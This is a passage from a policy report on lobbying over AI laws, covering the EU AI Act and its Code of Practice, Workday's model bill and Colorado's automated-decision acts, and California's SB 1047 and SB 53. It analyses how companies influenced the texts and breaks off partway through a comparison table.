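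The Act describes the stricter tier's duties only broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the details. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission drafted the Code with comments from about 1,000 participants, according to Euronews (2025). A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that does not sign must show compliance another way. Only official technical standards would give a company a legal presumption of compliance, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

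The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. But they must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

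### OpenAI's paper to EU officials

In September 2022, OpenAI sent a seven-page paper to officials at the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments and negotiates laws with the elected European Parliament. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper through freedom-of-information requests and reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system. It asked officials to scrap an amendment that would have made generative AI high-risk if people could mistake its output for authentic human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions.

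The version that the Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment. An exemption for systems that only assist human decisions had also appeared after OpenAI raised the issue. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an advocacy group, concluded that OpenAI "got what they asked for."

The documents show what OpenAI requested, and the order of events suggests that its lobbying may have had an effect. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the burden on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses, and the documents don't separate OpenAI's effect from theirs. The Parliament's version also set separate requirements for powerful "foundation models", and OpenAI said it supported the separate category. The company told Perrigo that it had sent the paper at policymakers' request and backed the EU's goal of safe AI.

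### France, Germany and the fight over foundation models

In May 2022, while it chaired the Council, France proposed regulating these models regardless of how they are used. But eighteen months later it joined Germany and Italy in a paper opposing binding rules. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* dates that paper to November 18, 2023. The table shows how the text changed during the dispute.

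| Date | Text | Rules for the models themselves |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's draft | None |
| June 2023 | Parliament's version | Binding duties for all foundation models |
| November 2023 | French, German and Italian paper | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Binding duties for general-purpose models, with four more in the stricter tier |

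Two young companies had campaigned for the position that the three governments took. One was Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023. Cédric O, an adviser and part-owner, had called for more regulation when he was France's digital minister, but in October 2023 he warned that the Act could "kill" the company. The other, Germany's Aleph Alpha, met with ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. In its lobbying papers, the company argued for regulating applications but not models, which became the German government's position. After a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron that Mistral also attended, the founder of another French startup wrote that he had seen the state announce a policy based on something he had said a week earlier.

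The companies clearly had access, but their effect is less certain. Both governments openly wanted a national AI industry, so their ministers may not have needed much persuading. TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* quotes Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, as saying, "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much."

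The companies also won only part of what they wanted. The final deal dropped many of the duties the Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights, but kept binding rules for models, which Mistral and Aleph Alpha had opposed altogether. Mistral's chief executive still called the result "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's called it "fine".

### Outside evaluation in the Code of Practice

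The first draft of the Code called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder. Industry representatives argued that the Code went beyond the Act by requiring outside evaluators, because the Act lets companies evaluate their own models. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the group on technical safeguards, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

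Microsoft's objections to the second draft survive in a two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*. The company sent it to Germany's economy ministry on February 10, 2025, according to its entry in the German lobby register, Microsoft Deutschland's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2024). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, describes similar papers from Google. The requests can be compared with what happened next:

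| Subject | Second draft | Companies' request | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Time, staff support, computing and "non-restrictive" access on request | Recognize alternatives after release, such as rewards for finding flaws | Final Code requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A risk that companies must assess | Make it optional | Third draft made it optional; it is not among the final Code's four required risks |
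| Performance indicators | Included | Simplify them | Third draft removed them |
| Copyright in other parties' datasets | "Due diligence" | Avoid having to prove compliance | Third draft asked for "reasonable efforts" to obtain information |

The companies mostly lost on outside evaluation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, thought the third draft was much weaker overall than the first, but found that it made outside assessment harder to avoid than the second draft did. Industry groups still called the requirement "burdensome" at that stage, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

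In the final Code, a company can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that already qualifies as a safe reference. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, so this exception should rarely help a company releasing its most capable model yet. The other exception applies if the company searches early and can't find qualified evaluators. A public call lasting 20 business days is one acceptable way to search, so a company that wants to avoid outside evaluation might easily qualify. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

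The change in how the draft treated discrimination is a better example of successful lobbying. Google and Microsoft asked for it in identical words, and the drafters made it in the next version. The matching words prove that the two rivals coordinated their requests or copied from a common text, but not that the drafters acted because of the requests. There was also a legal argument for the change, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much simpler systems can discriminate too.

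Model developers also had better access to the drafters than other participants did. They attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, while about 350 other organizations, including rights groups and smaller businesses, did not. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and according to one participant, the organizers said only minor changes were still possible.

The final text of the Code satisfied at least some of the industry. BSA (2025), whose members include Microsoft, welcomed its "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act". Microsoft signed the Code even though it still required outside evaluation.

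### Did the Act have a Brussels effect?

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively predicted that parts of the EU's regime would spread through both company practice and foreign laws. They thought the effect on companies was especially likely where large American technology firms sold high-risk systems.

That part of the prediction remains largely untested because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced that June that Parliament had approved amendments, and the Council gave its final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as December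 2, 2027, for the duties on listed uses and August 2, 2028, for those on AI in regulated products.

The official reasons for the delay included missing technical standards and unfinished arrangements for national oversight. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and their first harmonized standard for the Act appeared only in October 2026. Companies had also lobbied for a pause, but the missing standards were a real obstacle. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mainly bought time. Although the amendments loosened parts of the law, they also added a ban on "nudifier" apps.

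The rules for general-purpose models offer an earlier test, since they began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that refuse to sign are still subject to the Act.

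Signing the Code could produce Bradford's de facto effect if companies apply its safety testing to models they sell worldwide. But the Ada Lovelace Institute noted that the third draft drew largely on companies' existing practices, and CSIS cites an Oxford comparison that found the Code closely aligned with companies' own frameworks. If a signatory was already doing what the Code requires, its compliance is not evidence of a Brussels effect. Giving outside evaluators access would be better evidence, because Microsoft had complained that the proposed access went "far beyond" existing norms.

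South Korea's AI Basic Act, which passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026, plausibly borrows in part from the EU's act. It places extra duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy and hiring, a category that resembles the EU's high-risk one. Unlike the EU's act, it has no list of banned practices. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, while the EU can fine a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide revenue for the most serious violations. Korea's implementing rules also set the computing threshold for safety duties at 10²⁶, the figure used in the United States. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with risk tiers closer to Europe's in December 2024, and Colorado's 2024 act uses similar high-risk categories. Other jurisdictions have adopted the idea of sorting AI by risk more widely than the EU's penalties or its rules for models.

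### Shared authors or borrowed text

CSIS argues that frontier AI rules in the EU and the United States developed together between late 2023 and 2025, and doubts that the EU exported its rules to the United States. It argues that the first document to have international influence was American: President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators and remains the usual figure in state bills.

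Many of the same people also worked on AI rules in both the EU and California. Bengio publicly supported California's SB 1047, then chaired one of the Code's working groups. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair for the Code and co-wrote California's 2025 expert report. Some advocacy groups, in some cases with the same philanthropic funders, took part in both places, and the same few companies lobbied in both. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anderljung, who had predicted the Brussels effect, as another vice-chair.

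These connections make shared development plausible, but they also make direct borrowing possible, since someone who helped write the European Code could bring its ideas to California. CSIS also had a reason to play down European influence, because it was urging a federal government hostile to EU-style regulation to build on the states' work and not to regard state laws as imports. On the other hand, Laura Caroli, one of the paper's two authors, is an adviser in the European Parliament and might have been expected to give the EU more credit.

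The texts support CSIS on scope. California and New York use the American computing threshold and define catastrophe by deaths and damage, while the EU also counts violations of fundamental rights. The procedures match more closely. For example, the Code and California's law both set a 15-day deadline for many incident reports, a figure the EU had already put in the Act in 2024. California may have borrowed it, but a shared number is much weaker evidence of copying than the misprints in the fair-trade laws.

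The Code and SB 53 also both require safety frameworks, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own before either text existed. Company practice is therefore a likely source of both requirements. If so, developers influenced the rules on both continents before they lobbied over the wording of either text.

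## Automated decision laws: Workday's draft and Colorado's act

Colorado's 2024 AI act uses "high-risk" categories like the EU's, but it was based directly on a bill by James Maroney, the Connecticut state senator whose privacy law other states had copied. Workday, a company that sells personnel software, had sent Maroney its own draft bill. Colorado's act was the first broad state law on AI, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before its main duties took effect.

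These laws cover automated decision tools, programs that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical cover. An employer might use one to rank applicants, and a bank to approve mortgages. A single faulty tool can harm thousands of people. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023), a Michigan system wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015, and some of them went bankrupt or lost their homes. Amazon gave up on a hiring tool in 2015 after finding that it excluded women. The tool had learned from ten years of résumés that came mostly from men.

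Discrimination law already applies to many automated decisions, but people can't easily challenge a tool if they don't know anyone used it. Workday has a large stake in the rules. Its platform handles nearly one in four American job applications, according to slides it prepared for a task force of state legislators. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the company, alleging that its software had screened him out of more than 100 jobs. Workday says the lawsuit has no merit.

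### Workday's model bill

In early 2024 The Record obtained a draft law that Workday had marked confidential and that was circulating among state lawmakers and their aides. In *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, it reported that bills in New York, Washington, Rhode Island, Connecticut, Illinois and California contained language closely resembling the draft's central parts. Legislators had introduced all six bills between January 8 and February 15. The Record compared Workday's campaign to Amazon's campaign for its own draft privacy bill.

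Workday's part in these bills varied from state to state. Maroney said he had considered the company's ideas after its executives sent him the draft, and The Record found that key language in his bill matched the draft almost word for word. Workday said it was "pleased to have contributed" to a bill by California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Washington State representative Clyde Shavers said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies and talked to a California legislator. But Workday said it hadn't lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island. Sponsors there may have copied another state's bill, as some sponsors of privacy bills did.

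The most important clause in Workday's draft limited the law to tools that were the "controlling factor" in a decision. Workday may not have invented this clause, because Bauer-Kahan's earlier bill, AB 331, used the phrase "a controlling factor" in the spring of 2023. According to the committee's analysis from that April, AB 331 was based on a White House blueprint, and Workday isn't listed among the bill's supporters. Workday's *Towards Trusted Innovation* (June 2023) called AB 331 "a promising benchmark" and praised its "controlling factor" clause in particular. The company may have taken the phrase from AB 331, or suggested it to Bauer-Kahan before she introduced the bill.

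AB 331 also had a private right of action, which Workday's draft left out. Bauer-Kahan's next bill, AB 2930, let only public officials sue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). Workday and Microsoft supported that bill, and the change suited them. But nineteen trade associations had also opposed AB 331, so Workday's draft wasn't the only pressure on Bauer-Kahan to drop private suits. Many of those associations still opposed AB 2930.

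### When a manager signs off on a ranking

Workday's draft would cover a tool only if someone had developed and marketed it, or modified it, to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision such as hiring. For example, if a program ranks 200 job applicants and sends the top ten to a manager, who interviews five and hires one, the draft might not cover the program if its seller advertises it as advice for recruiters.

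The employer would say that the manager controlled the decision, so the law didn't apply and the employer didn't have to assess the program for bias or tell applicants about it. But the manager never opened 190 of the applications, so the ranking decided those rejections. A lawyer could argue that the program was the controlling factor in them. The employer's best answer would be that the clause depends on what the program was made and sold to do, and that the seller made it to give advice.

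The law would more clearly apply if the employer changed the program to reject the bottom 190 applicants automatically, and more clearly not apply if the manager read all 200 applications and used the ranking as a second opinion.

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the clause "a loophole that swallows the entire law." Critics told The Record that no company would admit that software controlled its hiring, and that this would be hard to prove without independent audits. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that an employer claiming the exemption wouldn't have to tell workers that it used the tool.

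Workday replied that lawmakers should distinguish a tool that controls a decision from one that gives insights to an informed person who remains accountable. It argued in a 2023 paper that software acting alone is riskier because it makes more decisions, faster and without human judgment. That is a sensible reason to apply different rules to the manager who reads every application, but a poor reason to exempt the ranking in the example, which removes 190 people as quickly as a fully automatic system would.

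The company also defended impact assessments, in which a business examines its own tool for risks, as "tried and tested". Scherer objected to impact assessments on the grounds that a company judging its own product has a conflict of interest. The company thought audits were promising in the longer term but premature, because auditors had no agreed technical standards or binding professional rules. The early version of California's SB 53 dealt with the same problem by delaying audits until 2030.

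### The ACLU and Brown University study

The Record's comparison covered a handful of bills. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2025), a study by the ACLU and Brown University, compared 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions with three model bills. Legislators introduced the 1,804 bills between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 1,564 of them in the states and 240 in Congress. The model bills were Workday's draft, ALEC's 2024 model act, and the Online Civil Rights Act, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published in December 2023.

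They divided the texts into sentences and discarded any shorter than ten words. A program then looked in each bill for the closest match to each sentence of a model and scored it according to how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. The researchers called a bill highly similar if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 percent or more. Few bills did:

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total |
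|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Three of the nine Workday matches came from Illinois, two from California, and one each from New York, Washington, Oklahoma and Rhode Island. None came from Congress, which accounted for five of the twelve matches to the model text from the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group. The Committee's text was therefore copied at least as widely as Workday's.

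The study supported The Record's findings in five of the six states and added the Oklahoma bill. Connecticut's SB 2 fell below the threshold, even though Maroney had received Workday's draft and considered its ideas, possibly because the researchers used only the latest version of each bill and Connecticut's Senate had cut SB 2 down before passing it. A bill can also borrow one decisive definition without sharing ten sentences. The researchers' summary, *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (2026), mentions the six bills and the added Oklahoma bill but not that Connecticut's did not match, so a reader could wrongly count seven matches.

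Pham and colleagues suggested that press coverage and opposition from advocates might partly explain why fewer bills matched Workday's text in 2025, but their study didn't test this. The drop was also small, from five bills to one, and the 2025 count covered only part of the year. Legislators may also have had a newer text to copy, since Colorado had passed its act by then. Pluribus News' *Bauer-Kahan rolls out new AI discrimination bill in Calif* reported similar bills in at least eight other states in early 2025.

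It is unclear who copied whom in the three matches from 2023. The researchers didn't know when Workday had shared its draft with legislators, and they acknowledged that some of the 2023 bills might have influenced the draft, which California's AB 331 makes plausible.

### From Connecticut to Colorado

Maroney also led a group of legislators who compared AI bills across state lines. He thought of it while working on Connecticut's privacy law, when he began talking to Robert Rodriguez, a senator writing Colorado's. By late 2023 the group met every two weeks and included about 100 lawmakers and staff from almost 30 states, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2023). The Future of Privacy Forum, the think tank that had advised on Virginia's privacy bill, worked with the group. It later grew to more than 200 lawmakers and other officials (Bracy, *US state AI legislation in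 2025*).

Maroney wanted states to use the same definitions so that companies could comply more easily. Many members had no background in technology, and he said they needed existing bills to refer to. Such a group helps states learn from one another, but it also lets a company address legislators from many states at once. A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to the group on March 1, 2024. By then legislators had introduced all six bills that The Record identified, so the presentation can't explain them, though earlier conversations might.

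The group later planned to write its own model bills. In an open letter that IAPP published in late 2024, 62 legislators from 32 states promised drafts for the 2025 sessions. They added that a model written by some members would not mean the others endorsed it. The signers included Bauer-Kahan, Shavers and Daniel Zolnikov, the Montana senator who had resisted lobbyists over his privacy bill.

Connecticut's SB 2 was the group's most ambitious early bill. Maroney introduced the 37-page bill in February 2024 and hoped it would become a national template. Rodriguez introduced Colorado's SB 24-205 that April. It mirrored the language of SB 2, according to MultiState's *Colorado Governor Receives Landmark AI Bill*. EPIC's *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024) reports that Rodriguez worked closely with Maroney on the draft. Their collaboration makes the evidence of copying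 strong even without a similarity score.

Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it and the House never voted. Colorado's legislature passed its version on May 8, the last day of its session, after removing rules on general-purpose models and on labeling AI-generated content and leaving only the part on high-risk decisions. Colorado therefore became the first mover with text borrowed from Connecticut, just as Virginia had enacted a privacy framework that failed in Washington State.

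### What Colorado required in 2024

The act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines this as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their race, age, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition covers only discrimination that was already unlawful, the main change was to make companies look for it in advance.

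A company that followed the act's detailed rules would have an advantage in court. The judge would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. The rules for a developer and an employer worked like this:

- **Before sale**, the developer had to give the employer documents on the system's uses, limits, training data and testing for bias.
- **During use**, the employer had to run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a major change to the system.
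- **Before a decision**, the employer had to tell applicants that it was using the system.
- **After a rejection**, it had to give the main reasons and explain how the system had contributed. The applicant could correct wrong data and appeal to a person.
- **If a developer discovered** that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known user.

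Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could avoid some of these duties. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and it required no independent audits.

Colorado's act classified a system as high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one, rather than using Workday's "controlling factor" test. A system was a substantial factor if its output assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. The ranking program in the earlier example meets that definition because it helps the manager choose, and a different ranking could produce a different hire. It would meet the definition even if the manager read every application, provided the ranking could still change the result.

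Workday nevertheless welcomed the law as "a critical first step" and hoped other states would align with it, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. The company had failed to get its version of the clause that critics disliked most into the first state law. But the act, like Workday's draft, relied on impact assessments and did not require audits or create a private right of action. Workday's support is consistent with a desire for one predictable rule.

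In California, Workday and Microsoft dropped their backing for AB 2930 as lawmakers amended it during 2024. The available accounts don't identify which amendment led them to do so, so the episode shows only that their support depended on the bill's details. The state Senate later cut the bill down to employment decisions, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it. When she tried again in 2025, she stood beside a labor union and the advocacy group TechEquity and said that this time she was working "in partnership with civil society."

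### Two years of attempts to change the act

Governor Jared Polis, a former technology entrepreneur, signed the Colorado act on May 17, 2024, but told legislators he did so "with reservations". In a letter that The Colorado Sun (2024) quoted, he worried about its effect on the industry and about a patchwork of state rules. He asked lawmakers to improve the act before its requirements took effect in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had asked him to veto it, complaining that lawmakers had rushed it through without studying which gaps existing law left.

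Companies soon proposed changes. BSA's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the software trade group's marked-up copy of the act, would have counted a system as high-risk only if someone had designed or modified it to make a consequential decision. A seller could have again argued that its ranking program only gave advice. BSA also proposed deleting the developer's duty to report discrimination to the attorney general.

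In 2025 Rodriguez introduced SB 318, which would have removed the same reporting duty, among other changes. The bill failed, according to the law firm Steptoe (2025). Kiowa County Press reports that Rodriguez's committee had worked on the bill with both industry and civil groups. The bill's overlap with BSA's request is evidence that a trade group's demand reached a bill, but it does not establish who persuaded Rodriguez, because other organizations also asked for changes.

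That August, Polis called a special session, and legislators postponed the act to June 30, 2026. A working group published a draft replacement in March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Elon Musk's xAI challenged the act in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the case. On April 27 the court halted enforcement while the case continued. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls the order a temporary restraining order, and the law firm Kelley Drye (2026) calls it an enforcement stay, but neither term means a final ruling that the act was unconstitutional. Attorney General Phil Weiser also said he would not enforce the old act that summer while the state prepared its new law, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

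Rodriguez and his co-sponsors introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it less than two weeks later, on May 14. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The court's order did not prompt the rewrite, because the working group had already produced its draft. But the order may have helped the rewrite pass, since legislators who preferred the old act could no longer count on the old act taking effect in June.

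### Notice in place of prevention

The 2026 act mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and give them a way to respond. It drops two of the old act's most burdensome requirements, risk management programs and annual impact assessments, according to a law firm's alert on Mondaq.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
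| Checking the system | Risk program and yearly impact assessment | Records and technical documents |
| Before the decision | Notice | Notice |
| After a rejection | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Description of the system's role within 30 days, correction of data, human review |
| Private right of action | None | None |

The act is weaker in its duties, but its scope is still fairly broad. It covers technology that companies use to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The clause on scope has had four versions in this history, and the ranking program shows how much depends on it:

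| Text | Tools covered | Ranking with a manager's sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's draft | Made, marketed or modified to be the controlling factor | Probably exempt |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Make the decision, or assist in it and could alter it | Covered |
| BSA's rewrite | Designed or modified to make the decision | Probably exempt |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Materially influence the decision | Probably covered |

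A rejected applicant in Colorado would therefore probably learn about the ranking and could ask a person to review the decision. But the employer would no longer have to check each year whether the program disfavored older applicants. That would leave individuals, who see only their own rejections, and the attorney general to find any pattern. Until 2030, if a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to correct it before suing.

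One provision of the new act does put pressure on software companies. It sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination lawsuits under existing law, and it voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of these tools. A software company that helped cause discrimination can't simply use its contract to pass the cost to the employer.

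The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it.

### Other states' versions

Virginia came closest to following Colorado. Its legislature passed HB 2094, a bill on high-risk AI, in early 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March. The sponsor, Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, had signed the open letter from Maroney's group.

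Maroney's own bill failed for a second time in 2025, as Pluribus News' *Q&A* reports. Connecticut then passed an AI law, SB 5, which Lamont signed on May 29, 2026, two weeks after Colorado abandoned its first act. The law firm Wiley's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes targeted rules for several uses of AI. The rules cover employment algorithms, companion chatbots, and labels for AI-generated content, among other subjects, according to VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill (2026), in *AI Regulatory Roundup*. The law still covers hiring, as the original project did, but as one subject among several narrower rules.

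New York Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who had also signed the letter, proposed a stronger bill, S 1169. It combined rules for high-risk AI with independent audits and a private right of action, two features that both of Colorado's acts lacked. Legislators in the same network could therefore take up the same subject and still disagree about the clauses that matter most to companies.

### Why the first mover's law did not spread

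Bills resembling Colorado's spread to other states but did not become law. Virginia's legislature passed one and Connecticut's Senate passed another, but the governor stopped the bill in each state. A lack of interest among legislators therefore does not explain why the bills failed.

Lamont feared that SB 2 would hold back innovation and put Connecticut at a competitive disadvantage. Polis expressed similar worries about Colorado's act in the letter announcing that he had signed it. Any legislator who proposed copying the act had to explain why the governor who signed it wanted it changed. Polis later backed a federal moratorium on laws like Colorado's, according to the Reason Foundation, a free-market group that opposed the act. Virginia's privacy law did not have this problem when other states copied it.

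The governors' doubts may in turn reflect lobbying. Business groups opposed the act from the start, and in 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was campaigning against similar bills. But Workday praised the act, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft were negotiating with legislators in several states. Without private records like those Reuters obtained from Amazon, it is hard to tell how much of the governors' doubt came from lobbying.

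Cost alone is a weaker explanation, because privacy laws also impose costs on companies and still spread widely. The Reason Foundation cites an estimate of about $20,000 per company for first-year compliance, but that estimate was for a similar California bill that applied to larger businesses. The amount is small for a bank but more serious for a startup.

The act's breadth probably did more to create opponents. It reached schools, hospitals, banks, insurers, landlords and most large employers, whether or not they built any AI. The 2026 act has special provisions for health care providers, insurers, lenders, schools and makers of medical devices, which suggests that these groups had objected. Such organizations have much less reason to fight a law that covers only a few frontier developers.

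Federal pressure can help explain why Colorado replaced its act, but it came too late to explain the earlier failures. Connecticut's first bill died in 2024, Virginia's veto came in March 2025, and Colorado postponed its act that August. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws followed in December 2025, and the Justice Department joined xAI's case the next spring.

The long delay also kept Colorado's act from gaining advantages that might have made it harder to change. MultiState had expected the gap of more than a year and a half to give lawmakers time to adapt the act to new technology. Opponents also had that time to fight the act, before any court had interpreted the duty of care or any rejected applicant had used the right to appeal. Other states could see the objections to the act but had no results to weigh against them.

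## Frontier AI transparency laws in California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the state's first attempt to regulate frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although it would have affected far fewer companies than Colorado's act. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, a much milder bill, and New York then rewrote its own act to match.

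### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, along with expensive modified versions of them. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down promptly. The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

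Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. The maximum would have been $10 million for a model whose computing cost $100 million, and $100 million for one whose computing cost $1 billion.

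Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. When writing the AI Act, EU legislators never considered a mandatory shutdown power or duties on computing providers.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate these risks and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Eight of the state's members of Congress also intervened, which *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls unusual for a state bill. Other critics worried about open models, because developers can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener had already partly addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another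 leading AI researcher, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, who owned a company it would have covered.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic sent its first letter on the bill in July 2024, offering support only if legislators amended it. The company wanted the state to punish developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, but to give officials much less power over developers before any harm occurred. It also asked legislators to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, an agency that would have overseen developers.

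In August, legislators amended the bill to drop the agency, limit the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred, and replace a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care. Wiener said he had accepted several, but not all, of Anthropic's proposals. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill had improved so much that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he added that the company was not certain of this.

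A company clearly changed SB 1047, though no company drafted it. An earlier draft, a written request and the sponsor's own acknowledgment are better evidence of influence than exists for most of the privacy and hiring bills. The amendments weakened the oversight officials could exercise before a disaster, but kept the audits, the shutdown duty and the duties on computing providers.

### Newsom's veto

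Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also said it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting.

Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, that it missed small models, doesn't explain why he later signed SB 53. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it covers small models no better than SB 1047 did. The two bills differ mainly in what they require. Newsom's second objection, or opposition from an industry based in his state, is a more likely reason for the veto.

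### How SB 53 came together

On the day of the veto, Newsom appointed experts to advise on rules for frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. The report did not endorse any bill, but it recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose enough for others to check them.

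Wiener already had a small bill, SB 53, before the legislature. Its first version kept two popular parts of SB 1047: protection for whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. On July 9 he expanded it into a transparency bill. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the experts for the new provisions. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to test their models and publish safety frameworks, and SB 53, according to the announcement, "codifies these voluntary commitments".

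Anthropic had published its own transparency proposal two days earlier. CSIS chose it for comparison because Anthropic wrote it for legislators, whereas other developers' frameworks described only those companies' own practices.

| | Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research and equipment | More than $500 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations |
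| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes |
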